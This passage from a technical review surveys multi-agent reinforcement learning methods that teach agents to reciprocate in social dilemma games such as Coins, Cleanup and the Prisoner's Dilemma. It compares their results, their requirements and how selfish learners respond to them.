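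Lerer and Peysakhovich compared this with a "grim" agent that plays selfishly forever once its partner departs from the cooperative policy. Their results in Coins were as follows.

| Strategy | Score when paired with a copy of itself | Own score against a selfish partner, compared with playing selfishly | What a partner gains by cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
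| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | +33 |

Two trained policies rarely choose exactly the same actions, so the grim agent treated harmless differences as defection and did no better than a selfish agent. Only approximate Markov tit-for-tat made cooperating worthwhile for its partner. It still lost 16 points to a selfish partner, which can exploit it again each time it resumes cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment to limit this exploitation.

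A selfish learner paired with this agent also learned to cooperate in Coins, and more fully than the innovators did with their imitators. Eccles and colleagues credit the agent's clearer response, which comes from switching between two well-defined policies. An imitator often finds no coin to steal in return before its partner's theft fades from the partner's score, whereas approximate Markov tit-for-tat keeps punishing until the partner has lost more than it gained from the theft.

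Eccles and colleagues also give three reasons why their method should scale better. First, the simulations require an accurate model of the game, and without one an agent has to learn to judge its partner during play. Second, training on the total reward may not produce a unique policy when there are several players. In Cleanup, where the best joint plans divide the work, five agents that had each learned a different plan might all go to the field. Lerer and Peysakhovich avoid this problem by assuming that any two cooperative policies work well together. Third, an agent with only two policies cannot easily match a moderately cooperative partner.

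### Judging by one's own reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer's *consequentialist conditional cooperation* uses the same two policies but does not need to observe what the partner does. The agent cooperates while its own average reward is above a threshold and plays selfishly while it is below:

threshold = (1 − α) × reward when both cooperate + α × reward when only the agent cooperates

In this formula α is between 0 and 1, and a larger value makes the agent more lenient. With α = 0.05 and the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the threshold is 2.85. Suppose the partner cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. The agent's average payoff falls to 2.7, so it defects. If the partner then cooperates while the agent defects, the agent earns 4 points a round. After two rounds its average is 2.92, so it cooperates again. Peysakhovich and Lerer compare such compensation to giving flowers as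 an apology. If the partner keeps defecting, the agent earns at most 1 point a round and its average stays below the threshold.

In a real game, rewards also vary by chance, so the agent sets its threshold by simulating games. It uses a low percentile of the rewards for mutual cooperation instead of the average, which makes it less likely to punish a partner for bad luck.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the method in Fishery, where two players live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so both players score more if each leaves the young fish for the other. The agents kept cooperating with cooperative partners and quickly stopped selfish partners from fully exploiting them. An imitator could not learn to reciprocate in Fishery without extra information, because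 its reward depends on the partner's conduct, which it cannot see. However, consequentialist agents need both players' rewards during training. The method also guarantees good results only in the long run, which is why selfish partners could exploit the agents in short games of the risky version of Pong.

### Matching by degrees

Wang, Hao and colleagues use their classifier and mixed policies to handle partial cooperation. Their agent smooths the classifier's estimates of its partner's degree of cooperation, adds a small constant called the *reciprocation level*, and uses the sum as the weight of its own cooperative policy in the mixture.

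Without the constant, nothing would move two matching agents out of mutual defection. Suppose both start at 0 and the reciprocation level is 0.05. If they estimate each other perfectly and don't smooth the estimates, each becomes 0.05 more cooperative at every update, and they reach full cooperation after 20 updates. Such an agent never becomes more than 0.05 cooperative towards a co-player that always defects. The contribution reward of McKee and colleagues similarly pushes agents towards cooperation.

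Wang, Hao and colleagues found that pairs of these agents reached full cooperation from every starting point they tried, including two defectors. This took only a few episodes in Apple-Pear but longer in Gathering. They attribute the delay to the classifier, which rates neither player in Gathering as cooperative until both stop firing their beams. The heavy smoothing in Gathering must have contributed too, since in Apple-Pear each new estimate replaced the old one. With the same reciprocation level, the climb from 0 to 1 would take about 1,000 updates in Gathering and 20 in Apple-Pear.

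They also tested the agent with a partner that alternated between cooperating and defecting on a fixed schedule. The agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator would have, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always defected. However, this partner did not respond to the agent, so an agent that always defected would probably have earned more for itself. The test shows that the agent can follow changes in its partner's behavior, but not that it benefits from doing so.

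**Matching weights.** Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, proposes matching how much each player cares about the other. The agent maximises

own return + w × partner's return

and sets w to its estimate of the weight that the partner puts on the agent's return, between 0 and 1. It can add a small constant to give the partner the benefit of the doubt.

This is very close to a reciprocity reward. A fixed w fails the test for reciprocity, but here w rises with the partner's kindness, so the bonus for cooperating does too. Like a Reciprocator's reward, the added term multiplies the partner's kindness by the good that the agent does in return. The main difference is that w cannot be negative, so Baumann's agent stops helping an unkind partner but never gains by lowering its own payoff to hurt one.

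The two designs also measure kindness differently. A Reciprocator measures the effect of its partner's actions, while Baumann's agent tries to infer the motive behind them. One of his methods starts with a probability for each possible weight and updates it after every action. Suppose the agent thinks its partner is equally likely to have a weight of 0 or 1, and the partner leaves a coin that a selfish player would leave 10% of the time and a cooperative one 90% of the time. The estimated weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the partner could not have reached the coin, both kinds of player would have left it, so the estimate does not change. The estimate therefore does not fall when a partner is unable to help, provided the agent can predict what each kind of player would do, which Baumann considers very difficult in general. His other method avoids this difficulty by finding the weight that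 best explains the agent's own recent rewards, but luck can distort that estimate.

Inferring motives could undermine cooperation with selfish learners. A selfish learner that cooperates to increase its own return still puts no weight on its partner's return. An agent that inferred this would set w to 0 and stop cooperating, and the learner would then have no reason to continue. A cruder estimate, which assumes that selfish players always defect, would work better here. Baumann ran no experiments on the proposal, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

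### When a favour cannot be returned directly

All these methods assume that an agent can help the partner that helped it. Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, built a four-player game in which this can be impossible. Each player collects coins in its own room. When a coin is collected, its owner gains 2 points, and the collector loses 1 point if the coin belongs to someone else. In the circular version, player A's room contains only B's coins, B's contains C's, C's contains D's and D's contains A's. If each player collects one coin, everyone gains 1 point overall, but nobody can repay the player who helped them.

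Le Gléau and colleagues therefore extended approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Their agent tracks who can help whom and who is currently doing so, looks for a circle of cooperation that includes itself, and helps the next player in that circle. In the circular game, groups of these agents earned a total of 0.65 points per step, compared with 0.06 for groups using ordinary tit-for-tat and 0.68 for unconditional cooperators. When pairs of players could repay each other directly, both kinds of tit-for-tat did well.

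A Reciprocator would probably fail in the circular game for the same reason as ordinary tit-for-tat, since it keeps a separate balance with each partner and can repay only that partner.

The extended method's weak point is recognising cooperation. When the agents were told who was cooperating, a player in the circular game gained 0.15 points per step by cooperating with them instead of defecting. When the agents had to work this out themselves, the player lost 0.16 points per step by cooperating. The agents also need a separate policy for each combination of players they might help, so each additional player doubles the number of policies.

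### Reciprocity from uncertain preferences

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) trains agents on randomly mixed rewards, without rewarding reciprocity or programming a rule for it. Before each training game, the method divides the agents into random groups. Each agent's reward is a randomly weighted average of its own score and the scores of the others in its group. The agents see only noisy versions of these weights, with more noise for some agents than for others.

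The weights stay fixed during a game, so the bonus for cooperating does not depend on what the partner does, and the reward fails the test for reciprocity. But the agent can learn something about its own reward from the partner's conduct. In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives its partner 4. If the agent's reward puts weight w on the partner's score and 1 − w on its own, cooperating in a single round increases that reward when w is above 1/3. On average, w is 1/2 when the two players share a group, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows nothing about its weights therefore expects w to be 1/4 and should defect.

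Now suppose the partner knows its own weights and acts on them. It cooperates only if it and the agent share a group, so after seeing it cooperate, the agent expects w to be 1/2 and should cooperate too. After seeing it defect, the agent expects w to be only 1/10 and should defect. An agent that is unsure whether its partner is a teammate therefore does best by responding in kind.

Baker then tested the agents in the original game, where each agent knew for certain that its reward was its own score. They cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Agents trained selfishly from the start always defected. Inferring who is a teammate is of no use in the original game, but by then the agents faced partners that responded to their behavior, and cooperating with such a partner benefits even a selfish player.

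Reciprocity emerged faster when the agents' information was noisier, and it never emerged when teammates shared rewards almost equally and all the agents knew the sharing weights. Training also worked better when the agents sometimes played against older versions of one another.

Some agents learned to judge partners they had never played. Baker had three agents take turns playing in pairs while the third watched. In one test, an agent only watched until the last round, when it played a partner that always cooperated or one that always defected. It usually treated the partner as the partner had treated others. In a harder test, the agent first built a good relationship with one partner and later had to choose how to treat both that partner and a defector. It cooperated more with the familiar partner, but far from perfectly.

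Baker reports in an appendix that the method also led to cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest without modification. But the method can be slow. In a survival game with enough food for two of three agents, 1,000 training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes, and the agents still did worse than a pair trained as a fixed team. They also cooperated selectively. In some runs, two agents kept the third away from the food, and the third accounted for up to 90% of the deaths.

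### Taking the partner's seat

*Reciprocal Q-augmentation*, the method of Morri and colleagues, lets an agent learn a cooperative policy without seeing its partner's rewards. The agent estimates what an outcome is worth to its partner by asking what it would be worth to itself if they swapped places:

cooperative value = Q(own action, partner's action) + a × Q(partner's predicted action, own action)

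Q is the agent's own value estimate, with its own action listed first and its partner's second. The added term swaps the two actions. A neural network predicts how the partner will respond to each action the agent might take, and the designer chooses the weight a. For the defecting policy, the agent subtracts this term instead of adding it.

If the agent predicts that its partner will cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is worth 3 + 3a, because a player in the partner's position would get 3, and defecting is worth 4 + 0a. Cooperating is therefore better if a is above 1/3, and the same threshold applies if the agent predicts defection. The cooperative policy on its own is thus unconditional, and a acts as a fixed weight on the partner's payoff. Subtracting the term produces a policy that will hurt the partner even if this lowers the agent's own payoff somewhat,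 whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent punishes by playing selfishly.

The agent reciprocates by switching between the two policies. Once the partner's running shortfall from cooperation passes a threshold, the agent plays the defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the shortfall to zero and returns to cooperation. Unlike approximate Markov tit-for-tat, it does not adjust the length of the punishment to the offence, but it needs no simulator and can learn both policies while playing.

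**Results in self-play.** Morri and colleagues first paired each learning method with a copy of itself, using only the cooperative policy, so these results test whether an agent can learn to care about a partner whose rewards it cannot see, but not reciprocity. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and the *Traveler's Dilemma*, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

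| Game | Highest possible joint reward | Two agents with the cooperative policy | Two PPO agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | Reached the maximum | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | Reached the maximum | 4 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | Reached the maximum | 14 |

The new agents also did better than QMIX, a method that trains agents on their total reward, but QMIX seems to have been a weak baseline here. Cooperating always raises the total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a method trained on that total should learn to cooperate easily, but QMIX failed to do so.

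The method worked equally well when the players had different payoffs. In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, one player kept the usual payoffs while the other got 7 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 9 for exploiting its partner and −4 for being exploited. When the first player cooperates, it gives its partner 11 points but estimates only 3, because it judges by its own payoffs. For the same reason, the second player gives 3 points but estimates 11. Both estimates are large enough to make cooperating worthwhile if a is above 1/3.

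Morri and colleagues also tested the method in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup that Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues introduced in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024). The grid has five rows and four columns, with an orchard on the left edge and a river on the right. Both players see the whole grid, and a game lasts 64 steps.

- **Dirt:** At each step, a new patch appears in the river with probability 0.35 if there is room. A player cleans a patch by walking onto it, which earns nothing.
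- **Apples:** A new apple appears with probability 1 if the river is clean, 2/3 with one patch of dirt, 1/3 with two and 0 with three or more. Eating an apple earns 1 point.
- **Zapping:** A player can zap the other from up to two cells away. This works 90% of the time and freezes the target for five steps.

Each game starts with three patches of dirt and no apples, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans. Dirt then appears only about once every three steps, so one player could do most of the cleaning while the other ate. That might be the most productive arrangement, but the cleaner would earn almost nothing.

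Over five random seeds, pairs using the cooperative policy earned the highest total reward of all the methods, shared it almost equally, and collected the most apples per patch of dirt cleaned. QMIX pairs also earned a high total but divided it very unequally. This is a better test than the matrix games because nobody labels the cooperative actions for the agents. It still does not test the switching rule, which the agent needs because a selfish PPO learner can exploit the cooperative policy.

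### How the methods compare

| Method | Clarity of the response | Degrees of cooperation | What it needs | Players in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitators (Eccles and colleagues) | Often weak or delayed | Yes | A hand-written score, or the partner's states and actions and similar roles | 2 and 5 |
| Reciprocators (Zhou and colleagues) | Learned, so it can vary | Yes | Full state, everyone's actions and rewards | 2 |
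| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (Lerer and Peysakhovich) | High | No, two policies | Both players' rewards in advance training, a simulator | 2 |
| Consequentialist conditional cooperation (Peysakhovich and Lerer) | High, but sometimes slow | No, two policies | Both players' rewards in advance training, simulated games; only its own reward during play | 2 |
| Mixed policies (Wang, Hao and colleagues) | Gradual | Yes | Two trained policies, labelled examples of play | 2 |
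| Matching weights (Baumann) | Untested | Yes | A way to predict what players with different weights would do or earn | None |
| Extended tit-for-tat (Le Gléau and colleagues) | High if it knows who is cooperating | Yes | Everyone's rewards in advance training, full state and actions, many policies | 4 |
| Random, uncertain preferences (Baker) | Learned, so it can vary | Possible, but not built in | Everyone's rewards during training, a great deal of play | 2 and 3 in the reciprocity tests |
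| Reciprocal Q-augmentation (Morri and colleagues) | High once it switches | No, two policies | Full state, the partner's actions, its own reward, fairly similar roles | 2 |

Eccles and colleagues suggested combining a learned measure of what to reciprocate with a switch between distinct policies, so that responses would be clear even in complex games. Reciprocal Q-augmentation comes close to this, but Morri and colleagues limited it to two players because an agent with only one partner knows whom to punish for a defection. In a group of five, an agent that stopped cleaning the river to punish one free-rider would also hurt the three who had helped.

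## What partners trained without the reward learn to do

A selfish learner paired with a reciprocating agent may learn to cooperate, may later go back to defecting, and may find a way to exploit the agent. Each outcome needs its own test, because a partner can cooperate in nearly every round and get very little back, or cooperate for thousands of games and then stop soon after it no longer benefits from doing so.

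### How soon an agent must retaliate

Retaliation teaches a selfish learner to cooperate only if it lowers the learner's return by more than defecting raises it. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 cooperates until its partner defects, and starts to defect too k steps later. A partner that defects from then on gets 4 points instead of 3 for k steps, and after that 1 point instead of 3. The gain is worth (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) and the loss 2γᵏ/(1 − γ), so permanent defection is unprofitable only if

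γᵏ ≥ 1/3

The agent may also retaliate inconsistently. Suppose that, after the delay, its probability of defecting is only q higher than it would be against a cooperator. Each extra defection lowers the partner's payoff by 3 points, so the condition becomes 3qγᵏ ≥ 1.

| Steps before the agent retaliates | Lowest γ that deters defection if the agent then always defects | Lowest γ if it then defects half the time |
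|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

If q is below one third, no discount factor is high enough to make cooperation the partner's best choice. For example, an agent that defects in 20% of rounds against a cooperator and 50% against a defector is clearly reciprocating, but its partner still does best by defecting.

With the discount factor of 0.99 that Eccles and colleagues use, full retaliation works after a delay of up to 109 steps, and half-strength retaliation works after up to 40. With Zhou and colleagues' 0.96, the limits are 26 and 9 steps. Retaliation in a later game has no effect at any discount factor, because a learner's return includes only rewards from the current game. For the same reason, defecting in the last k steps always goes unpunished. In Coins, Zhou and colleagues did not include the time remaining in the inputs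 to the agents' policies, which makes it harder for a partner to learn to steal only near the end.

These limits are generous because they assume that the learner knows its average return exactly. In practice, it has to estimate the effect of defecting from noisy games. Suppose defecting lowers its return by 1 point overall, while chance events move that return by about 5 points from one game to the next. After 25 games, the uncertainty in its estimate is as large as the effect, and after 100 games it is still half as large. The gain from defecting is immediate and easy to detect, but the retaliation comes later, and a longer delay puts more chance events in between. Hughes and colleagues met the same difficulty when training the agents that receive the intrinsic reward. When they delayed that reward, its benefit disappeared.

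### Selfish learners paired with Reciprocators

The clearest evidence that a selfish learner can become cooperative comes from Zhou and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection gives −2. They paired Reciprocators with several kinds of agent in the version where everyone learns from exact expected scores. These included LOLA and MFOS, the opponent-shaping methods described earlier, and M-MAML, which learns a good starting policy in advance.

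A player who cooperates in this game always loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so the two scores determine how often each player cooperated. The table includes those rates.

| Partner | Partner's score with a copy of itself | Partner's score with a Reciprocator | Reciprocator's score | Partner cooperates | Reciprocator cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | −1.98 | −1.06 | −1.03 | 96% | 95% |
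| LOLA | −1.09 | −1.08 | −1.05 | 94% | 93% |
| M-MAML | −1.17 | −1.13 | −1.05 | 92% | 90% |
| MFOS | −1.01 | −0.98 | −1.06 | 97% | 99% |

Two selfish learners cooperate with each other in about 2% of rounds, so pairing one with a Reciprocator changes its behaviour almost completely. The Reciprocator earns slightly more than its partner, so it sacrifices nothing to bring about this change.

A selfish learner's cooperation rate does not show how well its partner treats it. Paired with MFOS, the selfish learner also cooperated in about 94% of rounds, but MFOS cooperated in only about 53%. The learner scored −1.88, barely above the −2 it would have got from mutual defection. It scored −1.52 with LOLA and −1.28 with M-MAML, so it did best with the Reciprocator.

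MFOS defected against the Reciprocator about once every 30 rounds and finished only 0.08 points a round ahead, compared with a lead of 1.23 points over the selfish learner. Zhou and colleagues note that MFOS had the advantage of thousands of practice runs. They did not repeat the LOLA and MFOS pairings in games where agents learn from samples, because the Reciprocator's learning breaks LOLA's assumptions and collecting enough practice games for MFOS would have taken too much computing. Their evidence that Reciprocators resist exploitation by these methods therefore comes only from the simplest version of the simplest game.

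### Cycles of cooperation and exploitation

When both agents learned from sampled games, the Reciprocator again made the selfish learner more cooperative, but its own cooperation rose and fell. Zhou and colleagues explain the cycle as follows:

1. The Reciprocator learns to play something like tit-for-tat, and the selfish learner starts to cooperate.
2. As the learner's moves become predictable, its measured influence falls to zero. The reciprocal reward fades, the environment reward takes over, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner.
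3. This harms the partner, so the reciprocal reward becomes negative. The partner also defects more often, and its moves become less predictable, so they have a measurable influence again.
4. The reciprocal reward leads the Reciprocator back to cooperation, and the cycle repeats.

In the run shown, the Reciprocator's cooperation rate rose while the reciprocal reward was positive and fell while it was negative, which fits this account.

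The printed formula also suggests why the exploitation ends. Suppose a Reciprocator with a balance of zero has been cooperating 90% of the time and then defects without provocation. This first defection loses the Reciprocator no reciprocal reward because the balance was zero, but it has an influence of −1.8 on the partner, so the Reciprocator now owes the partner 1.8 points. With the weight of 5, a second defection would gain it 1 point from the game but lose it 5 × 1.8 × 1.8, or about 16 points of reciprocal reward. This penalty also depends on the baseline lagging behind the Reciprocator's behaviour, since a defection that the baseline already predicts has no measured influence and leaves the balance unchanged.

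A selfish learner in this pairing therefore ends up with a partner that usually cooperates but occasionally exploits it, rather than a stable agreement. Using a measure of kindness that doesn't adapt to the partner's habits, such as a fixed cooperative standard, should remove the main cause of the cycle, though nobody seems to have tried this with a Reciprocator.

### Which coins the selfish learner takes

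Zhou and colleagues found that a selfish PPO agent paired with a Reciprocator in Coins collected about as many coins as before, but a larger share of them were its own colour, so it stole less from its partner. Both agents collected coins at close to the fastest possible pace and earned positive rewards. The theory predicts this pattern if retaliation lowers only the value of stealing.

When Lee and colleagues checked this result with the released code, 62% of the coins the selfish learner took were its own colour, averaged over four random seeds. The figures were 47% and 53% in two control runs without a Reciprocator. The selfish learner's share was higher, as expected, but the second control run exceeded the 52% limit they had set in advance, so they call the check uninformative. The effect is also modest. If 62% of the coins each player took were its own colour and the victim lost 2 points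 per theft, the players would average about 0.23 points per coin, compared with 0 for players who ignore colour and 1 for players who never steal.

Teaching a partner may also be unusually easy in Coins. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can often tell what the players have just done from the current positions of players and coins, so it can respond to a theft without remembering it. They suggest STORM, a set of longer games in which agents need memory, but did not have the computing power to run them.

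### A tournament with the opposite result

Lee and colleagues' tournament suggests that a Reciprocator can itself be exploited. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and exploiting a cooperator earned 5. Over 50 matches of 20 rounds, the selfish learner averaged 1.93 points a round against the Reciprocator, which averaged 1.08, its lowest score in any pairing. The Reciprocator earned less than its opponent in all eight of its pairings. MFOS beat it by 2.61 to 1.55, a far larger margin than in the original experiment.

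The larger reward for exploitation is unlikely to explain the difference. Deterrence depends on the ratio of the gain from defecting on a cooperator to the full drop in reward from exploitation to mutual defection. That ratio is one half in both games (2 to 4 here and 1 to 2 in Zhou and colleagues' game), so the partner should tolerate the same delay in both.

The difference in how the agents learned is a more likely cause. The selfish learner calculated exactly how each change in its policy would affect its score, while the Reciprocator had to learn from sampled practice matches. The selfish learner can therefore discover that defecting raises its score before the Reciprocator has learned to retaliate. Each agent also had only 50 matches, and the scores average over all of them, including the early ones. The released code did influence a selfish learner under conditions closer to the original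 ones, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that a Reciprocator needs time to learn to deter defection and can lose heavily in the meantime.

Results also varied in other games. In Chicken, where both players do badly if neither gives way, the Reciprocator outscored the selfish learner by 2.69 to 2.08. In Stag Hunt, the Reciprocator scored 1.92 and the selfish learner 2.26, although the selfish learner scored 3.94 when paired with MFOS. A selfish learner does not need the threat of retaliation to hunt the stag, and a partner that sometimes retaliates by hunting hare makes it harder for the learner to discover that hunting the stag together gives a higher score.

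### Removing the imitators

An agent that learns to cooperate alongside imitators does not necessarily keep cooperating without them. Eccles and colleagues took an innovator that had learned to clean the river in Cleanup alongside four imitators, then ran several copies of it together without imitators and let them continue learning. The copies soon became more selfish, and both their contributions and their collective return fell.

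The innovator's reward had not changed, but the effect of its cleaning had. Suppose each unit of cleaning costs the cleaner c apples and produces b apples, which five agents share equally. If m imitators follow the innovator's example, its cleaning benefits it when

(1 + m) × b / 5 > c

For an agent to learn to clean, b must exceed c if it has four imitators, 2.5c if it has one, and 5c if it has none. When b is between two of these thresholds, the same agent will learn to clean in the group with more imitators and to stop in the group with fewer.

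The experiment removed the imitators and also replaced one innovator with several, so it changed two things at once. If all the copies cleaned at the same time, some of that work would have been unnecessary, and learning to do less of it would not have been selfish. But cutting only unnecessary work should have raised their collective return, which instead fell. The results also cover only Cleanup and appear as curves without printed totals. A useful further test would keep one innovator and replace the imitators with agents that always clean. The innovator should then stop cleaning too, although the river would stay fairly clean.

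Reciprocating agents are therefore poor temporary teachers if their pupils will keep learning. Freezing the innovators' policies before removing the imitators would keep the innovators cleaning, but any selfish learner that joined the group could then exploit them. There seems to be no equivalent experiment with Reciprocators, so it is unclear how quickly a selfish learner influenced by a Reciprocator would go back to defecting once the Reciprocator was removed.

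### Cooperating unconditionally or switching

Morri and colleagues studied similar questions without adding a reward. They paired selfish PPO agents with agents that used reciprocal Q-augmentation, either with the cooperative policy alone or with the rule that switches to a defecting policy after being treated badly. They chose PPO agents as the hardest partners to influence, because pairs of them had earned the lowest joint rewards in the earlier experiments.

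One version of the switching agent learned both of its policies in advance and then stopped learning, while the other learned them during play with the PPO agent. The PPO agent kept learning in both cases.

| Game | Highest possible joint reward | Two PPO agents | Cooperative policy alone (its reward + PPO's reward) | Switching, learned in advance | Switching, learned during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
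| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 0.7 + 3.7 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 2.9 + 3.8 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 4.9 + 8.5 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the unconditional cooperator earned less than the 1 point it would have got from mutual defection. The two average rewards imply that the PPO agent cooperated in only about 22% of rounds. Their joint reward of 4.4 was still more than twice what two PPO agents earned, so the total alone would hide the exploitation. Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents have a similar weakness in groups.

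In Stag Hunt, a player can earn at most 4 points, by hunting together with the other player, so the PPO agent's average of 3.8 suggests that it usually joined the hunt. The cooperator's lower and much more variable reward (2.9 ± 1.7) probably comes from runs in which the PPO agent took longer to join or never did.

Switching raised the joint reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 5.99 out of 6. For a reward that high, both players must have cooperated in at least 99% of rounds, so neither can have exploited the other much. By the end of training, the switching agent used its cooperative policy almost all the time. The prospect of punishment seems to have been enough to keep the PPO agent cooperating.

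The joint reward is less informative in the Traveler's Dilemma, where it is always twice the lower of the two numbers the players name. A total of 16.8 could mean that both players always named the same number and averaged 8.4 each, or that one always undercut the other and averaged 10.4 to the other's 6.4. Morri and colleagues report only the total for these pairings, so some exploitation may have continued in the version that learned during play.

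**CleanUp-Lite.** Switching was less helpful in the small version of Cleanup:

| Average over five runs | Two PPO agents | PPO with the cooperative policy alone | PPO with the switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reward | 14 ± 5 | 18 ± 5 | 16 ± 2 |
| Apples collected by the PPO agent | 40 ± 40 | 100 ± 60 | 80 ± 29 |
| Dirt cleaned by the PPO agent | 160 ± 40 | 160 ± 90 | 189 ± 22 |

The ranges overlap so much that none of these rankings is secure. If the averages are right, the switching agent got its partner to clean more, but the pair did better when the agent always cooperated. The PPO agent cleaned no more with the unconditional cooperator than with another PPO agent, but collected more than twice as many apples. This could be an efficient division of labour, exploitation, or both, and the published results do not include the cooperator's share.

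Punishment also takes time away from cleaning and eating in this game. During training, the switching agent tried to zap its partner about 60,000 times, compared with 31,000 for the unconditional cooperator and 11,000 for the cooperative policy in self-play. About 12,000 of the switching agent's zaps succeeded, and a frozen partner can neither clean nor eat. An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can punish a defector and return to full cooperation in the next round, but in CleanUp-Lite dirt builds up during the punishment and leaves both players worse off after it ends.

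Defection is also harder to recognise here. If the switching rule misclassifies a useful division of labour as free-riding, the agent will punish its partner for something that benefits the pair.

### Partners that are still learning and partners that are not

All of these results depend on the partner still learning, because retaliation cannot change a frozen policy. A partner with a frozen policy may still respond to the agent during a game, as tit-for-tat does, and the agent can get such a partner to cooperate by treating it well. But if the partner always defects, a reciprocating agent can only limit its own losses.

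This affects how forgiving the agent should be. With payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, an agent that cooperates once every ten rounds with a constant defector loses 1 point each time, so it averages 0.9 points a round instead of 1. If the partner is still learning, the same moves give it a chance to discover that cooperation is rewarded. The agent cannot tell a learning partner from a constant defector within a single game, because learning shows up only as a change from one game to the next.

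The Reciprocator partly adjusts to this by itself. Zhou and colleagues note that the reciprocal reward shrinks when a partner's policy stays the same over many games, which stops the Reciprocator from trying to influence a partner it cannot change. But the reward also shrinks when the unchanging partner cooperates, so the Reciprocator should eventually act like a selfish learner and exploit that partner. The defecting phase of the cycle above looks like the start of this exploitation, except that a learning partner can respond.

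What a partner learns also depends on whether the agent teaching it is still changing. Lee and colleagues developed DUOS, an agent whose learning rule they trained to earn as much as possible over a series of matches. Paired with DUOS, a selfish learner ended up cooperating in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16%. When the researchers replayed the series with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, the selfish learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds by the end.

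DUOS's final policy therefore did not make cooperation worthwhile. The selfish learner had come to cooperate because of how DUOS changed its policy from match to match, and as a result it averaged 0.90 points a round, less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual defection. The same test would show whether a Reciprocator has to keep learning for its partner to cooperate. If a selfish learner still learned to cooperate with a frozen copy, the Reciprocator's policy would itself deter defection, as tit-for-tat does. Morri and colleagues' results show that a teacher can stop learning and still succeed if it keeps responding to its partner's actions.

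### Pairings that researchers have not tested

No published experiment seems to have paired people with agents trained on a reciprocity reward. Two experiments from 2026 are similar and suggest what such a test would need. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. A single chat before the first round raised cooperation with the chatbot from 49% to 84%. When people could chat before every round, they tended to reciprocate with a human partner but to cooperate unconditionally with the chatbot. The chatbot started cooperatively and rarely defected first.

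A high rate of cooperation between people and a reciprocating agent would therefore not prove that reciprocity caused it. The experiment would also need, for comparison, an agent that cooperates whatever people do, and it would have to check whether anyone tried defecting, because people who never defect don't learn how the agent responds to defection.

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups of three people played ten rounds of a public goods game with one bot, which always contributed, contributed conditionally or never contributed. The experimenters told some groups that the bot was human and others that it was an AI. Cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on this label. Researchers could adapt the design by replacing the bots, which followed hand-written rules, with a trained agent. The agent's influence might be weak, however, because players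 received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole. They could not tell who had retaliated or against whom, an extreme case of blurred retaliation.

The partners in these experiments mostly learned alongside the reciprocating agent, so the two could develop compatible habits. A partner trained elsewhere may cooperate in a way that the agent misreads. Suppose an imitator in Cleanup joins a partner that learned to take turns. When the partner goes to the river, the imitator follows, although one cleaner would be enough. When the partner returns to the apples to let the other agent take its turn, the imitator soon stops cleaning too, so the river gets dirty even though both agents are cooperative. If the imitator uses a niceness network, the new partner may also behave in ways that were rare in the network's training data.

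Eccles and colleagues always surrounded one innovator with imitators, so it is unclear how many imitators a group needs. By the formula above, a single imitator among selfish learners would make cleaning worthwhile only for the agent it followed, and only if each unit of cleaning produced more than 2.5 times the reward given up to do it. The closest result for a lone agent comes from Harvest, where one envious agent was enough to restrain four selfish learners. But that agent could fine a specific offender, and an imitator in Cleanup cannot target its retaliation in this way.
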